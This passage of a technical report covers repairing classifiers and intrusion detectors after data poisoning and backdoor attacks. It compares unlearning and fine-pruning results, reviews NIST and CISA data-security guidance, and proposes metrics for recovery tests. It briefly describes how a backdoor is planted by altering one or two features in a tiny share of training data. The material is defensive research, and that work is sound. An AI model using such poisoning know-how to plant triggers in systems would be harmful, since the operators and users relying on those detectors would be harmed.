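Goel and colleagues found one method that could remove a backdoor when given only 10% of the poison, or 50 images. The method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the other data. A backdoor depends on a few such parameters. The method did not help at all with confusion between two classes, which is spread more evenly across the model. The method also reduced accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on another.

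In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods against various types of poisoning. They found that the methods failed to remove the poisoning's effects, and judged them to offer limited benefit over retraining.

Later work has improved on some of these results. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modified the dampening method to handle outliers better and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) does not need the original training data. It estimates the direction in which the poison moved the model's weights and moves them back. The table shows some of its results for images in ten classes. "Attack" is the share of images with the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants.

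| Model | 2% poison: accuracy | 2% poison: attack | 10% poison: accuracy | 10% poison: attack | 20% poison: accuracy | 20% poison: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95.8% | 100% | 95.6% | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Repaired with Potion | 95.3% | 2.3% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| Repaired by subtraction | 90.8% | 2.1% | 77.7% | 2.2% | 88.2% | 2.0% |
| Ideal repair | 95.9% | 0% | 95.8% | 0% | 95.7% | 0% |

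Potion did very well with 2% poison but left the model nearly unusable with 10% or more. On a similar set with 100 classes, it kept accuracy between 73% and 82% and attack success below 3% at all three poison levels. Subtraction was more consistent but lost at least five points of accuracy on the ten-class set. For a detector that receives 10,000 mostly harmless items a day, a five-point loss could mean about 500 more false alarms.

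*MUBox* (2025), which compared unlearning methods on many tasks, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even though it assumed that the operator had found all the poison. One method maintained accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. A 2026 paper on unlearning for privacy, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, still describes existing methods as degrading quickly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

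*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) combines unlearning with rollback in a defence for models that summarise text. The defence updates the weights to increase the model's loss on the detected poison. Every ten steps, it tests the model on 500 clean examples and returns to the previous checkpoint if quality has dropped below 95% of its original level. With about 1,000 poisoned items, this takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

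For a detector with only two classes, correcting the labels may be safer than raising the loss. In the linear classifier with logistic loss from the earlier section on mathematical models, raising the loss on an attack item x falsely labelled harmless adds ηx/(1 + e^(−w·x)) to the weights, while ordinary training with the corrected label adds ηx/(1 + e^(w·x)). At a score of 0, both add 0.5ηx. At a score of 3, when the classifier already classifies the item as harmful, raising the loss still adds 0.95ηx but ordinary training adds only 0.05ηx. Raising the loss therefore needs a limit on the number of steps, because it does not slow down by itself as ordinary training does.

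Goel and colleagues saw a related advantage in a medical test with two classes. Moving the model away from the false label worked well with relatively little of the poison identified, because only one other label was possible.

An attacker can also make the repair slower. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned items that increase the computing time some unlearning methods need to remove them. An operator who measured repair time only on ordinary deletions could greatly underestimate how long repair would take after such an attack.

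### Finding and pruning a backdoor in a flow detector

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tried to repair an intrusion detector without access to its original training data. The detector is a neural network that classifies network flows using more than 80 features, such as duration and the time between packets. The attacker plants a backdoor by altering one or two features in a tiny share of the training flows.

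To find the altered feature, the researchers change one feature at a time in attack flows and look for the smallest change that makes the detector classify most of those flows as benign. This test alone is not enough, because clean detectors are also sensitive to some features. For example, when they poisoned the rate of returning packets, that feature ranked only 21st.

They therefore train a second network of the same design on a small set of trusted data and run the same test on it. For each feature, they calculate two kinds of drift between the detectors. Let d be the difference in the smallest change needed, and a the difference in the highest success rate, each divided by the largest such difference for any feature. The drift score is

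(d + a + √(d² + a²))/3.

With this score, the poisoned packet rate rose from 21st place to first, at 0.986. When the researchers poisoned flow duration, it scored 1.07 (d = 1, a = 0.88), while the next feature scored 0.667. But in another test, the poisoned feature came second with 0.889, behind an unaltered one with 0.914. This contradicts the paper's statement that the poisoned feature always scored clearly higher than the others.

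An operator also cannot conclude from the score alone that a detector contains a backdoor. Because the researchers divide by the largest difference, some feature always has d = 1 and therefore a score of at least 0.667, even if both detectors are clean and differ only by chance. The operator would need to know how large the differences between clean detectors usually are before this division.

The repair, called fine-pruning, targets neurons that respond differently when the trigger is present. The researchers switch off the most suspicious ones until the attack mostly fails, then briefly train the network on new clean data. The table shows how often password-guessing attacks with the trigger passed as benign.

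| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Fine-pruning nearly removed the backdoor at four of the five poisoning levels, but at 0.005% it left about a quarter of the attacks undetected. Spelter and colleagues note that this is the smallest amount of poison with which the attack always worked. They do not explain why that should make the backdoor harder to remove, and with only one result per level, the difference could also be due to chance.

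Both the comparison network and the final training need data with trusted labels. If labels take 30 days, these data will be at least 30 days old unless analysts label newer flows. Fine-pruning also leaves the training set unchanged, so the next retraining could plant the backdoor again. The researchers suggest using the suspicious features to find and remove the poisoned flows where the data are available, but they report results only for pruning.

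### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning recommends protecting training data with access controls, data checks, and records of its origin and integrity. It lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as possible repairs for a model with a known backdoor.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to track where their data come from and to record changes in a signed log that allows additions but no edits. It also recommends checksums to detect altered data and digital signatures to authenticate revisions.

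In the example, these measures would not have stopped the attack, because the labels were already wrong when the pipeline stored them. But the log would help the team recover. If it records each item's source and the date of each label change, the team can find everything that came from the same sender and reconstruct what the detector learned on any given day. Before putting a checkpoint back into service, the team can also check whether someone has altered it.

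### What a recovery test should measure

A recovery test can show whether rollback and recovery work in practice. The poisoned copy of the system should process a recorded stream in its original order and receive each label only when it originally became available. If the recording is old enough, the testers already know the true labels and can measure the results without waiting another month.

The test should record five things:

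- **Time to notice** is realistic only if the staff responsible for noticing do not know when the test starts.
- **Time to restore** runs from the discovery of the attack until a repaired detector is in service, including any search for the poisoned items.
- **Remaining attack success** is the share of new attack items that the repaired detector misses.
- **Accuracy on clean data** should include recent items, because a rollback may do well on old ones and badly on new ones.
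- **Resistance to the same attack** requires running the attack again after the repair. If the pipeline still presumes new items harmless, a slightly different type sent at 20 a day will again build up 600 false labels.

None of the studies in the table measured how long it takes to notice an attack, because they all begin after someone has discovered it or identified some of the poison.

| Study | Time to restore | Remaining attack success | Accuracy on clean data | Same attack again |
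|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | No | Yes, as accuracy on affected images | Yes | No |
| Shan and colleagues | Tracing time only | Not for a repaired model | No | No, but tested attackers who try to evade tracing |
| Cao and colleagues | As work saved, not time | Yes | Yes | Partly, as missed devices kept attacking during recovery |
| Spelter and colleagues | No | Yes | Described as preserved, without figures | No |

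Remaining attack success is hard to interpret without a comparison, since a detector may miss some of the attack items even if nobody has poisoned it. The operator should therefore train another copy on the same stream without the poison. Let m_p, m_r and m_c be the shares of attack items that the poisoned, repaired and never-poisoned detectors miss. The share of the damage that the repair has undone is

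(m_p − m_r)/(m_p − m_c).

If the poisoned detector misses 95%, the repaired one 51% and the never-poisoned one 40%, the repair has undone 44 of the 55 percentage points of damage, or 80%. In the case of the 20 items a day, the never-poisoned detector may miss nearly all of them too. The denominator, which is the gap between the poisoned and never-poisoned miss rates, is then close to zero, and a better measure is how soon the repaired detector learns to catch the new type.

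The number of test items also limits what the operator can conclude. If a repaired detector catches all 100 independent attack items in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all 1,000 in a larger test, that upper bound falls to about 0.3%.

The operator should repeat the test with attacks that start at different points between two retrainings, using only the checkpoints and records that the real system keeps. A team with five weekly checkpoints would pass if the attack started just after a retraining but fail if it started on a retraining day. A longer investigation would require more checkpoints. If 14 days passed between the first true label and the decision to stop updating, the team would need seven checkpoints even if the attack started just after a retraining.
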